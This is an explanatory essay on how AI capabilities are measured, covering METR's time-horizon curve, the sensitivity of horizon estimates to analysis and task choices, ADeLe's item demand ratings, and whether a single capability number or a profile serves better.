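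People now use such scales for more ambitious claims, such as how much progress has sped up. In November 2026, METR reported that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

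To measure the speed of progress, a scale must rank models correctly, and a step of 0.1 must mean the same amount of progress everywhere on it. The second condition is hard to check. Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 units and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 about 0.6, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that their data on early models are sparse. Their method for detecting sudden accelerations also gave false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations where no acceleration had occurred, and they recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

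### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, rather than by how models score on it. Researchers can then compare two models that took different tests, even if no model has taken both, provided that the human times for the two tests are comparable.

METR has used about 230 tasks, from one-second questions to projects of more than 20 hours, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempted the work, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relied on estimates or on times from quality checks. Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

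P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is item response theory with the logarithm of the human time t as the task's difficulty and the logarithm of h as the model's ability. h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it depends heavily on the slope β. If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours with a slope of 1 and about 71 minutes with a slope of 0.6.

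A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

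Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They also say in the post's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

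Part of the difficulty is that when a model solves most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where its limit is. Before the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

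Other work has no automatic check for success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how well models do either kind of work.

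### How firm a time horizon is

In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much its estimates depended on its own analysis. Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls from 12 to 9 hours |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | Falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes |
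| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | Falls by 10–15% for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Falls by perhaps 30%, but possibly by nothing or by 60% |

In the 15-minute row, better results give a lower 50% horizon because of how the curve is fitted. The formula predicts that a capable model will succeed almost every time on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve and move its 50% point towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length and the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

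Human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. The longest time estimates in the set are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data usually are.

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analytical decisions. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A chart that mixed horizons from the old and new sets would exaggerate or hide progress.

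The published horizon also reflects differences in elicitation. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small development set, so one model may run in Claude Code and another in a simpler scaffold. This is a reasonable way to find out what each model can do, and METR documents it openly. But a table that lists only "12 hours" omits the scaffold, the token limit and the version of the task set.

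METR also tested how well different curves predict results on unseen tasks. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining families, and predicted the missing results. A curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise. This supports changing the formula to use a shared slope, but all the tasks came from METR's own collection.

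Results from ordinary work are a harder test of a common scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also gives OpenAI an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that the 80% horizon implied by the models' scores on the Epoch index is 33 times as long.

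METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data, although the figures may describe different models. Much of that gap could arise because METR timed contractors who were new to each task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would account for nearly all of the 12-fold gap at 50% success, but would still leave about a threefold gap at 80%. Time horizons therefore seem a poor guide to how much daily work a company can hand over without checking it.

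Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the measure tells us almost nothing of substance because the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. That is too strong, because although these faults cast doubt on what "12 hours" means outside the test, they would have to change over time to create a false upward trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also reports similar exponential trends in other areas, such as self-driving and computer use. The horizons differed between domains, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

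### Rating the demands of each item

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", replaces the single difficulty with a set of ratings. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced it with 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning as well as knowledge of particular subjects. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers write a rubric for each scale, with levels from 0 to 5 and examples.
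2. A language model uses the rubrics to rate every item. The first version covered about 16,000 items from 20 benchmarks.
3. The evaluator runs the system under test on those items and finds the level on each scale where it starts to fail.
4. A separate program, called an assessor, learns from the ratings and results to predict whether the system will succeed on a new item.

A question on a science test might be rated 2 for quantitative reasoning, 2 for knowledge of physics and 0 for understanding other people's beliefs. The same rubrics apply to every benchmark, so questions from different tests can be compared even if no model has taken both tests.

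Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare the result to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which is much more useful for predicting the next jump than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts at unknown heights. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes another use of the ratings, which is to find out what a benchmark measures. For example, a "reasoning" test is mislabelled if most of its items get high ratings for knowledge.

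A model's success rate tends to fall gradually as tasks get harder, so the evaluator has to choose a success rate that counts as the limit. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes fixing a threshold in advance, such as 10%, and finding the difficulty at which the model's success rate drops to it. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of items at level 1, 60% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and 5% at level 4. Its capability level is about 2.3 with a 50% threshold and 3.7 with a 10% threshold. The lower threshold makes sense for a security company worried about attackers who can keep trying, but levels based on different thresholds are not comparable.

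On kinds of item missing from its training data, ADeLe's assessor gave probabilities that differed from the actual success rates by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for a language model fine-tuned for the same job. An evaluator can therefore put more trust in its estimate that a system is 70% likely to succeed on an item. The assessor was only marginally better than the fine-tuned model at predicting which items the system would get right, so it adds little help in identifying failures.

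Prunty and colleagues address the concern that using a language model to rate tests for language models is circular. They argue that the rater only applies a rubric written by people, and that agreement between models and human experts on such work is well established. This is reassuring about the average rating, but the rater could still underestimate demands that are hard for models and easy for people, and changing the rater could shift the whole scale.

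The ratings also describe the item alone, so a calculator or web search can remove a demand without changing its rating. If a system refuses hard biology questions or runs out of tokens on long ones, its profile will wrongly show a lack of knowledge or reasoning unless the evaluator catches the problem first. Memorised answers make a system look more capable than it is.

### One number or a profile

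The most common objection to a single scale is that it hides uneven abilities. Ho and colleagues accept this and found examples in their own data. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. Abilities can be just as uneven within one job. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

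A single number still predicts most scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of essentially the same data in which two components explained most of the variation between models. One component was close to Ho and colleagues' general capability scale, and the other separated models with Claude's mix of strengths and weaknesses from the rest. One number is probably enough to follow progress over several years.

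Someone choosing a system for a particular job needs more detail than a single score gives, which is the argument for profiles. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities they chose themselves and found larger differences between capabilities than between model families, so an average across capabilities would have hidden most of what they measured.

But profiles are harder to use than they look. ADeLe's scales overlap so much that 11 broader ones predicted success about as well as the original 18. A 4 for working memory and a 4 for understanding other people are both high, but they don't represent equal amounts of ability because they come from separate rubrics. And to rank systems, someone has to decide how much each scale matters and combine the scores, which turns the profile back into a single number.

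Prunty and colleagues got their weights by asking 410 employees in six fields which capabilities their work required. The resulting suitability score reflects the importance of each capability but doesn't show whether a system meets the minimum for the job. Suppose a job needs at least level 3 on four equally important capabilities. A system with levels 5, 5, 5 and 1 averages 4 and scores higher than a system with 3.5 on all four, although only the second system can do the job. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which systems to pilot, and employers should check the lowest levels in a system's profile before starting a pilot.
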